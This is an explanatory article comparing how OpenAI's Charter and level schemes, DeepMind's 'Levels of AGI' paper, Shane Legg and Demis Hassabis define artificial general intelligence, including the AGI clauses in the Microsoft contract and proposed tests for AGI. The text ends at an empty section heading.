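# How Demis Hassabis, OpenAI and DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" paper define artificial general intelligence

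## What AGI means and how OpenAI has defined it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, unlike a chess program, which can beat any human at chess but do nothing else. Researchers and companies disagree about exactly what a system must do to qualify. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, grades systems separately on how well they do tasks compared with a stated group of humans and on how wide a range of tasks they can do. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company Alphabet, reserves the term for a system that has all the cognitive capabilities of humans and shows them consistently.

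### Where the term came from and why it matters

Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, writes that a small community of researchers rallied around AGI in the 1990s, when the field was in one of its slumps and anyone who talked about building thinking machines looked like a crank. They expected machines to pass the human level, which Ben Goertzel, one of the group, calls "an arbitrary point". They saw AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses any human. Many people now treat AGI and superintelligence as the same thing.

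The term has since come to matter in practice. Musser credits it with steering trillions of dollars of investment, and for years valuable rights under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main commercial partner, depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years, which nobody can estimate without knowing what counts as AGI.

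### The Charter definition, phrase by phrase

The Charter also contains OpenAI's definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the text unchanged since at least March 2019.

"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that does excellent work only while a person breaks the job into steps and checks each one. OpenAI doesn't specify how much supervision is too much, so it is unclear whether a system that works alone for a week and then needs an hour of correction would qualify. The Charter uses the plural "systems", so on a literal reading several narrow programs, each good at one trade, could meet the definition together. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft uses the singular, "a highly autonomous system", as The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), so one system would have to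 meet the whole definition. The drafters may have meant nothing by the difference, but it affects how much generality the definition requires.

OpenAI's definition requires AGI to "outperform humans", so a system exactly as good as people at every job would not qualify. But OpenAI does not specify in what respect the system must be better. Suppose a program writes a slightly worse report than an analyst does, in one minute and for a few cents. Many employers would prefer the program, but whether it has outperformed the analyst depends on whether cost and speed count as well as quality.

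"Most" is the most permissive word in the definition, because a system can be very bad at almost half of all economically valuable work and still qualify. The Charter does not exclude what researchers call jagged intelligence, which means being very strong on some tasks and weak on others that humans find easy.

The phrase "economically valuable work" ties OpenAI's definition to what people will pay for. This makes it uncertain whether the definition covers abilities without a clear price, and DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" objects that these may include artistic creativity and emotional intelligence.

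Defining AGI in this way still has considerable advantages. It requires no theory of intelligence and no view on whether machines can be conscious, and one need only look at what a system accomplishes. Machines that outperformed humans at most paid work would also visibly change hiring, wages and the output of firms, which matter to people with no interest in AI research. Even Tech Trenches (2026), a newsletter hostile to OpenAI's recent claims, grants that one could check the Charter definition "because it pointed at payroll". In September 2025 OpenAI published something like a partial check, GDPval, which tests economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. As Tech Trenches points out, though, GDPval scores single tasks done in one go, whereas people hold jobs for months.

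Anyone applying the definition strictly would have to settle several questions that OpenAI leaves open, including which humans the system has to outperform. It is much easier to outperform the average bookkeeper than the best one, and easier still to outperform a random adult at bookkeeping.

The Charter also does not specify how to count work, which matters a great deal when physical labour is included. Take an imaginary economy in which physical jobs take up 60% of working hours and earn 40% of wages. A system that beats everyone at desk work but cannot do physical work would do "most" of the valuable work if it is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. The Charter does not exempt physical work, so read literally, its definition covers building, nursing and farming, and AGI might require good robots. Many people who use the definition seem to have only desk work in mind.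 That is a much easier standard, and the definition would need a word such as "cognitive" to express it.

The total also changes, because when machines make some kind of work cheap, its share of the economy tends to shrink and people shift to work that machines still do badly. A system might easily meet OpenAI's definition if it is measured against the work humans were paid for in 2018, but might never meet it if it is measured against the work that remains after the system arrives.

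### Looser wordings

OpenAI often departs from the Charter's definition. Its *About* page defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and OpenAI used the same phrase in a post about planning for AGI. This wording omits the Charter's references to autonomy and work. A program that only answered questions and never acted on its own could be smarter than any human and still fail the Charter's definition. A system might also outperform people at most paid work through speed, patience and low cost without being smarter in any sense a psychologist would recognise. "Generally" could mean "across the board" or "as a rule", and "smarter" raises the question of what intelligence is, which the Charter's definition avoids.

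In the planning post, OpenAI also describes the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". This view of how the technology develops is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with any contract or promise that takes effect at a definite moment.

OpenAI has also described AGI in two other ways. In a court filing against Elon Musk, one of its founders, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", without specifying at what. In October 2026, the description attached to OpenAI's home page defined AGI as "a system that can solve human-level problems". This is the lowest bar of all the versions, since it doesn't require the system to outperform humans and doesn't include the word "most". It is also very close to the second step of a scale that OpenAI drew up in 2024. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that same year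 that OpenAI had reached that step.

### OpenAI's five-level scheme

OpenAI showed the scale to employees at a company meeting in July 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made it public two days later, with details from a company spokesperson. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) repeated the short descriptions that Bloomberg had reproduced from an OpenAI document.

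| Level | Short description in OpenAI's document | Further detail from Bloomberg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in July 2024 |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting for a user |
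| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The most advanced level |

Executives told the staff that OpenAI was at level 1 and close to level 2. They described the scheme as a work in progress, open to feedback from employees, investors and the board. The descriptions of level 4, for instance, covered both aiding in invention and coming up with innovations. These are different achievements, and a good search engine arguably does the first.

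None of the five levels is labeled AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noticed this and asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at level 5, level 4, or some level 6 not yet on the list. The Charter requires autonomy, which suggests at least level 3, but a system can act for days and still do most jobs worse than people do. Level 5 looks like more than the Charter requires, because running a whole organization takes more than outperforming its individual workers at most tasks. The Charter's AGI therefore falls somewhere between levels 3 and 5, but the scheme does not specify where.

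Olivier Toubia, a professor of business at Columbia, observed in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) that every one of OpenAI's stages except reasoning had more to do with business uses than with science. That is fair but unsurprising, since OpenAI had already defined AGI by economic value. The order of the levels is a more serious problem. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many people act as agents without being able to solve problems at doctoral level. If people can have one ability without the other, machines may gain them in a different order, and then a single number will not describe how far a system has got. Axios added that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as AGI itself.

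Altman used the scheme for a few months. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reported that he said in September 2024 that the reasoning abilities of a new model, o1, were taking the company from the first level to the beginning of the second, and that the third would follow relatively quickly. At OpenAI's developer conference that autumn, he said that o1 had "clearly" reached level 2. A transcript of the video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* includes his explanation that the company had adopted levels because the word AGI had become "so overloaded".

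The scheme seems to have lapsed since then, without any announcement. OpenAI wrote on X in July 2024 that it would share more soon, but it has since offered dated targets instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* gives two: a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would define such a researcher when the time came, rather than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out the company's plan without using levels. Their three goals are the automated researcher, a faster-growing economy and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth, but they do not explain what would make a personal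 assistant an AGI.

### AGI in the Microsoft contract

AGI is harder to leave vague in a contract than in publicity, and OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft had to specify what would follow if it arrived. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". That year's contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, used the Charter's wording. Goldman quotes OpenAI's rule that its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that any such system would fall outside Microsoft's licences. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a strong reason to want a demanding definition.

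In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a later agreement, from 2023, included a financial test for AGI. Maxwell (2024), in *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'*, gave the version that most people remember, in which AGI is a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. The original report, in the passage that Willison reproduces, says more specifically that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, a total of about $100 billion. The systems did not have to have earned the money already, although it is hard to see how anyone would have proved such an ability without pointing to earnings. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the agreement combined the profit test with wording much like the Charter's.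 On the profit test alone, a program that could only trade shares could have counted as general intelligence if it traded well enough. At the time OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the test put AGI, for contractual purposes, a long way off.

The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would end, as would Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those had already expired in 2030. The new agreement also lowered the stakes of a declaration by letting Microsoft keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft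 and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had disclosed neither the panel's members nor its criteria. As late as February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

Those terms ended two months later. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not use the term AGI, so at first the end of the AGI clause had to be inferred from that phrase. Willison did so the same day, adding "as far as I can tell". Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, stated it without qualification and added that OpenAI might now never have to announce that it had reached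 AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed the change at the September briefing where he welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". According to Tech Trenches, he said that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

### The principles of April 2026

The day before the amended agreement, OpenAI published a new statement of its values, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It keeps the sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define the term, and uses it only once more, compared with twelve times in the considerably shorter Charter. The five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and most of what Altman writes under them concerns AI that people already use and the data centres needed to supply it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*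 (2026) concluded that OpenAI had toned down its rhetoric about AGI as its ultimate goal.

OpenAI now gives the term AGI a smaller role, but its ambition has not shrunk. Altman warns against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and says he wants to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. The new principles no longer treat AGI as a definite endpoint. They also omit a promise that depended on having one, the Charter's commitment to stop competing with a project that gets close to AGI first. Altman says only that he expects periods when OpenAI has to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further. OpenAI has left the Charter online beside the new text, with the promise and the 2018 definition still in it.

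## DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" paper

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) treats AGI as something a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind, first circulated in 2023 and uses the term "AGI" for four of the levels on its scale. A year later, OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scheme with no level called AGI. The DeepMind paper appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2024 and reached its fifth version in September 2025. That version renames one level but keeps the 2023 ratings, so its examples are out of date.

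### Six principles for a definition

Morris and colleagues began by reviewing nine existing definitions. These included Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, the definition in OpenAI's Charter, and a 2023 argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that the language models of the day were already AGI. From the review they drew six principles that they think any definition should follow.

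"Levels of AGI" proposes judging a system by its capabilities rather than the processes behind them. A system does not have to think like a person or be conscious to count as AGI. Scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious, and language models already do well without learning as humans do.

"Levels of AGI" also argues that a definition should cover both generality and performance. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig held that generality was the key property, and that models able to discuss almost anything were general enough to count as AGI. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably does not yet perform well enough to qualify, despite its breadth.

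The third principle in "Levels of AGI" is to include cognitive and metacognitive tasks and leave out physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask a person for help. The paper insists on them because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use, so a general system has to be able to learn. It also notes that most definitions already omit physical tasks and that robotics lags behind other kinds of AI. The lag is a weak reason to leave them out, since a skill can be part of general ability even if it is hard to build into a machine. But the principle does settle whether AGI must be able to do physical work, which OpenAI's Charter leaves open. A robot body would make a system more general, but a system that cannot lay a brick or lift a patient can still reach the top of DeepMind's scale.

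Morris and colleagues want to assess a system's potential, not its deployment. They count a system as an AGI once it has demonstrated that it can do the required tasks at the required standard, whether or not anyone uses it. Requiring deployment would introduce legal, social and ethical obstacles unrelated to ability. If a country repealed a ban on programs that diagnose patients, for example, the programs would be no more capable the next day. The drawback is that real use exposes faults that a demonstration can miss. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this with DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022. They rate its pictures "Expert" but suspect that it was only "Competent" in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best work.

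The fifth principle in "Levels of AGI" is ecological validity. The paper recommends testing with realistic tasks that people value, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons, because the measures that are easiest to automate may miss the skills people want from an AGI.

Finally, a definition should describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. The paper follows the example of the standard levels for self-driving cars, which gave regulators and engineers a common vocabulary. Each level of AGI could have its own tests and list of risks. Morris and colleagues associate the "Expert" level with job losses, for example, and expect many concerns about existential risk to arise only above it.

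### The grid

"Levels of AGI" places AI systems on a grid of performance and generality. The examples below come from the paper, and the general systems among them date from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI: ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
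| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | Competent AGI: not yet achieved |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Expert AGI: not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Exceptional AGI: not yet achieved |
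| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | Artificial superintelligence: not yet achieved |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill being tested. To rate a system's written English, one would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. This can make "Competent" a far higher standard than the word suggests. Many people are average translators, tax accountants or radiologists, but nobody is all three, and a system at the 50th percentile in most such fields would have a range that no human has ever had. If the tasks are everyday ones, such as following a recipe or summarising a letter, nearly every adult has the skill and an ordinary person would qualify as "Competent". The difficulty of reaching each level therefore depends on which tasks are tested.

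DeepMind researchers have since set a higher standard for superintelligence, the top level. On the grid, it means doing a wide range of tasks better than any human can. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe it as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote both papers. A system that surpasses every individual chemist might still achieve less than a drug company with ten thousand employees, so it could meet the older standard but not the newer one.

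### What counts as "most" tasks

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI has to match the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and it may be Expert or even Superhuman on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall. That rating soon became outdated. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, among AI's recent achievements.

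Morris and colleagues expected such unevenness. They suggest that developers list a model's mixture of levels in its documentation, so that users and policymakers do not rely on the overall rating alone. They also warn that the order in which a system gains skills can matter for safety, for example if it gains strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

"Levels of AGI" is much less clear about how uneven a system may be before it loses its rating. "Most" could mean 51%, but the paper's discussion of testing says that the share of tasks a system must pass will probably be "a very high percentage", though short of 100%, since individual people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. The paper also says that showing a system is not an AGI at some level "simply requires identifying tasks that people can typically do" and that the system cannot do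 adequately. Taken literally, this would let a handful of ordinary failures disqualify a system that passed everything else. The paper does not settle which of these rules applies, and the choice could decide whether a system with jagged intelligence qualifies. A bare majority would admit many systems that fail Hassabis's requirement of consistency.

### Where older definitions fall

Morris and colleagues say that Competent AGI is probably the closest match for many earlier ideas of AGI. These include Legg's own description of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, roboticist and AI researcher Murray Shanahan's description of a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human, and "artificial capable intelligence", a term from Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind. Suleyman proposed testing a system by giving it $100,000 and seeing whether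 it could make $1 million within several months.

"Levels of AGI" places the Charter definition two levels higher, at Exceptional AGI, and gives it a mixed assessment. The paper approves of its focus on what systems accomplish rather than how they work, and of economic value as a possible yardstick. It only mildly doubts that the definition covers abilities with no clear price, since creativity can sell books and emotional intelligence may help someone run a company. Its stronger objection is that a system has to be in use before it can produce economic value, and a capable system might stay out of use for legal or ethical reasons. That would count against a definition based on actual earnings or job losses. It is a weaker objection to the Charter's wording, because one can test whether a system outperforms people at paid tasks without deploying it, as OpenAI later did with GDPval.

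Morris and colleagues also doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. But the Charter dates from 2018, so the closure is poor evidence of what its drafters meant.

"Levels of AGI" also doesn't explain why the Charter definition belongs at the 99th percentile. A system that outperformed just over half of all professionals would only just reach the Competent level. The higher placement makes sense if the Charter's "outperform humans" means outperforming nearly everyone who does the job, which is one possible reading.

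The grid also differs from the Charter in not requiring autonomy. Morris and colleagues give autonomy a separate six-step scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher steps possible, but people may prefer a lower one for safety, education or enjoyment, so a company could build an AGI without ever letting it act alone.

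### The missing benchmark

The framework's main weakness is that it lacks a benchmark, meaning an agreed set of tasks on which to measure a system. Without one, the percentiles look more exact than they are. The paper presents its own ratings as approximate and leaves open which tasks to include, how many a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. Morris and colleagues did not attempt a benchmark in the same paper because they considered the work too complex and in need of outside views. They said the benchmark should keep growing as testers think of new tasks, and should include open-ended work that people may have to judge by hand.

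In March 2026 DeepMind proposed a way to fill the gap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which Morris and Legg co-wrote, divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones together.

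Testers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and range from things people find easy to things few can do. They should also be "held out", or kept private, so that the answers cannot have been in the system's training data. An independent body should check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Testers would compare the system's results with people's to draw up a cognitive profile, which gives the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

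A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half of the sample in each. One at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny because no practical sample includes the full range of human talent. They do not say which profile would amount to AGI.

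Unlike the 2023 grid, this plan measures systems against adults in general, not just adults with the relevant skill. Most people who finished secondary school cannot program, so a system that wrote mediocre code would beat most of the sample, although it might rank below half of all programmers. But the plan also requires a system to do well in every faculty, not just on most tasks, which is closer to Hassabis's standard. Great strength in reasoning can therefore no longer make up for poor learning.

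A profile could still hide weak spots within a faculty, because the simplest way to score a faculty, as Burnell and colleagues describe it, is to combine the results of all its tasks. Memory, for instance, covers both knowing facts and recalling particular events, so a system that knows a vast number of facts but can't recall yesterday's conversation might still get a decent score. Physical ability is also partly included again, since the full list of abilities under generation includes controlling a body or a robot.

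So far the test is only a design, and the paper profiles only three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academics on new ones. The gap in learning is a particular problem because many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given, while Burnell and colleagues think a robust system should be capable of continual learning, meaning that it keeps learning from new experience after training and retains what it learns.

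Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, since that is how people use it, but looking up a historical date on the internet tests a system's ability to search rather than its memory. They also concede that researchers have not yet established how scores on the ten faculties relate to success at practical work. Until someone does, a good profile would not replace trying the system on the job.

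### Minimal and full AGI

According to Burnell and colleagues, Legg came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper. Legg set out a simpler scale of his own in a 2025 Google DeepMind interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*.

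Legg defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Superintelligence goes beyond full AGI. If the grid's tasks include specialist work, minimal AGI requires less depth than the grid's Competent level, because most people lack specialist skills in most fields.

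Legg is stricter about breadth. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported that he would require a system to pass every task in a comprehensive set of typical human tasks. Teams with access to every detail of the system would then spend months looking for weak points, and would have to find none. This avoids choosing a pass mark and makes it harder for a developer to succeed by preparing for a known test. The outcome would still depend on how hard the teams looked and on what they accepted as a typical task.

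In that interview, from December 2025, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, with full AGI three to six years after it. He had already said in an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he expected AGI around 2028.

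## Hassabis's definition and his criticism of early AGI claims

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and Suleyman, uses "AGI" to mean something close to Legg's full AGI. In an interview at Davos, he said that an AGI must exhibit every cognitive capability that people have, "and I mean all" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). He had used nearly the same words a year earlier and said that he and his colleagues had held this view consistently (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*).

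Hassabis, who has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, measures machines against people because he considers the human brain the only "existence proof" that general intelligence is possible. He explains this in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Manyika, who is also a senior figure at Google. Brains that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent the scientific method and build telescopes and jets. He concludes that we won't know for sure that a machine is fully general until it matches everything we know the brain can do.

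This supports a cautious test better than it supports a definition. A machine that matched everything brains have done would certainly be general, but a machine that fell short might be general too. Most people never come up with a theory of physics, and nobody doubts their general intelligence because of it. Hassabis would presumably answer that they have the same kind of brain as Einstein. But that answer makes generality depend on what a system's design makes possible, whereas his definition refers to what the system exhibits.

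He also connects the definition to the Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any algorithm given unlimited time and memory. Hassabis sees the brain as a rough biological version, which could in principle learn anything computable. In practice it has to specialise, because time, memory and information are limited. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. Hassabis takes generality to mean the potential to learn almost anything, since the theorem rules out being the best at everything. An ordinary laptop is also a rough Turing machine, because it can run any program that fits in its memory. Unlike a brain, which can often work out for itself what to do, it needs somebody to supply the program.

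### What a system would have to do

Hassabis's "all" is much stricter than the "most" in OpenAI's Charter, because a single missing capability disqualifies a system. In January 2025 he listed several that were missing: reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a goal into steps and those steps into smaller ones.

He also wants consistency, which rules out jagged intelligence. He told Manyika that the models of the time could solve very hard problems from the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and then fail at elementary mathematics when someone put a question slightly differently. A human mathematician would not do that. People do make careless mistakes, but other people can usually predict where. An examiner can pass a surgeon after a limited number of tests because anyone who manages the hard ones can almost always do the easy things too.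 A jagged system's success on hard problems is poor evidence that it can do easy ones.

Hassabis considers learning "almost a defining feature" of AGI. He told Kantrowitz that "when we say general, we mean general learning". A typical language model's internal settings stay fixed after training, even when it looks up a fact and uses it in a conversation. Developers can put a user's data into the context window, the material a model can take into account at one time, but Hassabis wants continual learning that changes the model itself. He said DeepMind had done this in games, but in January 2026 nobody had yet found a way to do it with large general models.

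The hardest requirement is invention at the level of the greatest scientists and artists. Hassabis thinks coming up with an important conjecture is much harder than proving one. By his account, even AlphaFold, the DeepMind program for predicting protein structures that won him a Nobel Prize, falls short because people had set the problem it solved. He wants a new theory of physics, or a new genre of art rather than a pastiche of old ones. He also said that it "doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve", meaning the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By the same reasoning, AI's recent proof about the Navier–Stokes equations would not be enough, since people posed that question long ago. This requirement could remain unmet however much AI improves at solving problems, and somebody has to judge which new conjectures are deep.

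At Davos, Hassabis added "physical intelligence" to his definition, pointing to the elite athletes in town, and said that robotics was still far behind. This requirement goes beyond "Levels of AGI", which excludes physical tasks, and arguably beyond his own word "cognitive". He doesn't always include it. In September 2026 he, Legg and Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Their launch essay requires an AGI to match the human brain in every cognitive capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. That would include athletic skill only if controlling a body counts as cognitive.

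The launch essay also says that today's systems fail at some basic tasks, but that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". According to the French report *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind*, the directors said the technology still lacked consistency and creativity. Their definition is not formally Google's, because the DeepMind Institute tells readers not to take its essays as the company's official view.

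### Testing for flaws and for invention

In May 2025 Hassabis suggested that experts should need months to find a flaw in an AGI, which is mainly a test of consistency. He told Manyika that an average person could easily think of things language models could not do, such as learning a new game. The longer a skilled team needs to find a flaw, the rarer the remaining flaws probably are. A developer also cannot prepare for the test by training on a known set of questions.

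The result depends largely on what counts as a flaw. Psychologists could quickly find errors in human reasoning, so testers would have to exclude failures that most competent people share. Legg's similar test for minimal AGI does this by using only tasks that people can typically do. Hassabis's "all" seems to let testers try anything that any human has done, which gives them far more ways to find a flaw.

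Hassabis proposed the Einstein test in February 2026. In this test, developers would train a system only on knowledge from before general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and see whether it arrived at the theory. He had put the idea more loosely in January 2025, when he asked whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, or invent the game of Go instead of just playing it.

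Reports disagree about the cutoff date and the target. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis says 1910, and the target is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gives 1911 with the same target. 程 (2026), in the Chinese report *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives 1901, with Einstein's 1905 papers as the target, including those on special relativity and E = mc².

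Whether the cutoff is 1910 or 1911 hardly matters, but a cutoff of 1901 makes it a different test. By 1910 Einstein had published special relativity and suggested that someone in a small closed room could not tell gravity from acceleration, the idea from which general relativity grew. Only a system with the later cutoff could read this work. With the 1901 cutoff, though, the target would be special relativity, which was easier to reach because other physicists were also approaching it by 1905. Hassabis names general relativity, so the later cutoff is better.

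Either version would be hard to run. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a system might fail only because it had too little training data. If it succeeded, critics would ask whether the data included later text. The system might also propose thousands of theories, and examiners who already knew the answer could pick out the right one, doing a large part of what Einstein had to do himself.

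Some DeepMind researchers doubt that current methods could pass. *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告：从AGI到ASI,世界可能进入"连续爆炸"时代*, AI寒武纪's Chinese summary of DeepMind's report on superintelligence, describes an "abstraction barrier" proposed by Lerchner, one of the report's co-authors. He argues that today's systems are good at recombining existing human concepts but lack a mechanism for forming new ones. A model trained on science from before Newton would therefore struggle to derive general relativity, however much data it had.

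Hassabis wouldn't accept one rediscovery as sufficient. He told Manyika that he would want several clear inventions before he considered a system a candidate for AGI, and would then want an exhaustive search for weaknesses.

### His replies to OpenAI

OpenAI described GPT-5, its main model of 2025, as PhD-level. Hassabis responded that September, as reported in Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says calling AI PhD Intelligences is ‘Nonsense’*. He said that the models had some PhD-level abilities but were "not in general capable", and that they could still make mistakes in high-school maths and simple counting. He said general intelligence should mean "performing across the board at the PhD level".

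That is a good reply to anyone who infers general ability from expert answers in a few subjects. His alternative is a strange standard, though, because people with doctorates don't meet it either. A chemist with a PhD, for example, is usually a layperson in law. The alternative is also lower than the standard he set at Davos four months later, since very few people with doctorates produce anything like general relativity.

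Sam Altman told Kantrowitz in late 2025 that AGI was under-defined. In Kantrowitz's paraphrase, Altman wished everyone could agree that "we've sort of whooshed by AGI" and were moving towards superintelligence. When Kantrowitz asked Hassabis about this at Davos, Hassabis replied, "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not." He said that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain" and that it had always had a scientific definition.

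Hassabis's claim about a scientific definition is hard to accept, because Morris and colleagues, at his own laboratory, reviewed nine definitions that differed on basic points. He has kept to the core of one definition while OpenAI has used several, but that doesn't make his the standard definition in the field. His complaint about marketing doesn't depend on this, though, because nobody can check a company's claim to have passed AGI if the company doesn't specify what it means by the term.

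Kantrowitz then brought up a joke from social media that companies can't be close to AGI if their business model is advertising. OpenAI was planning advertisements in ChatGPT at the time. Hassabis called such plans "tells" and asked of those who said AGI was around the corner, "why would you bother with ads then?" This is his weakest argument, because a laboratory that expects AGI in a few years still has to pay for computing until then, and advertising can help it do so. Google funds DeepMind and earns most of its revenue from advertising. Hassabis said only that there were no plans "at the moment" for advertisements in Google's Gemini app.

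Hassabis also has a competitive interest in a demanding definition. If the public accepted that OpenAI had built AGI, DeepMind would have lost the race he has spent his career on. But he holds Google's models to the same standard, and he stated the definition before the claims he was rejecting.

### Whether he is describing superintelligence

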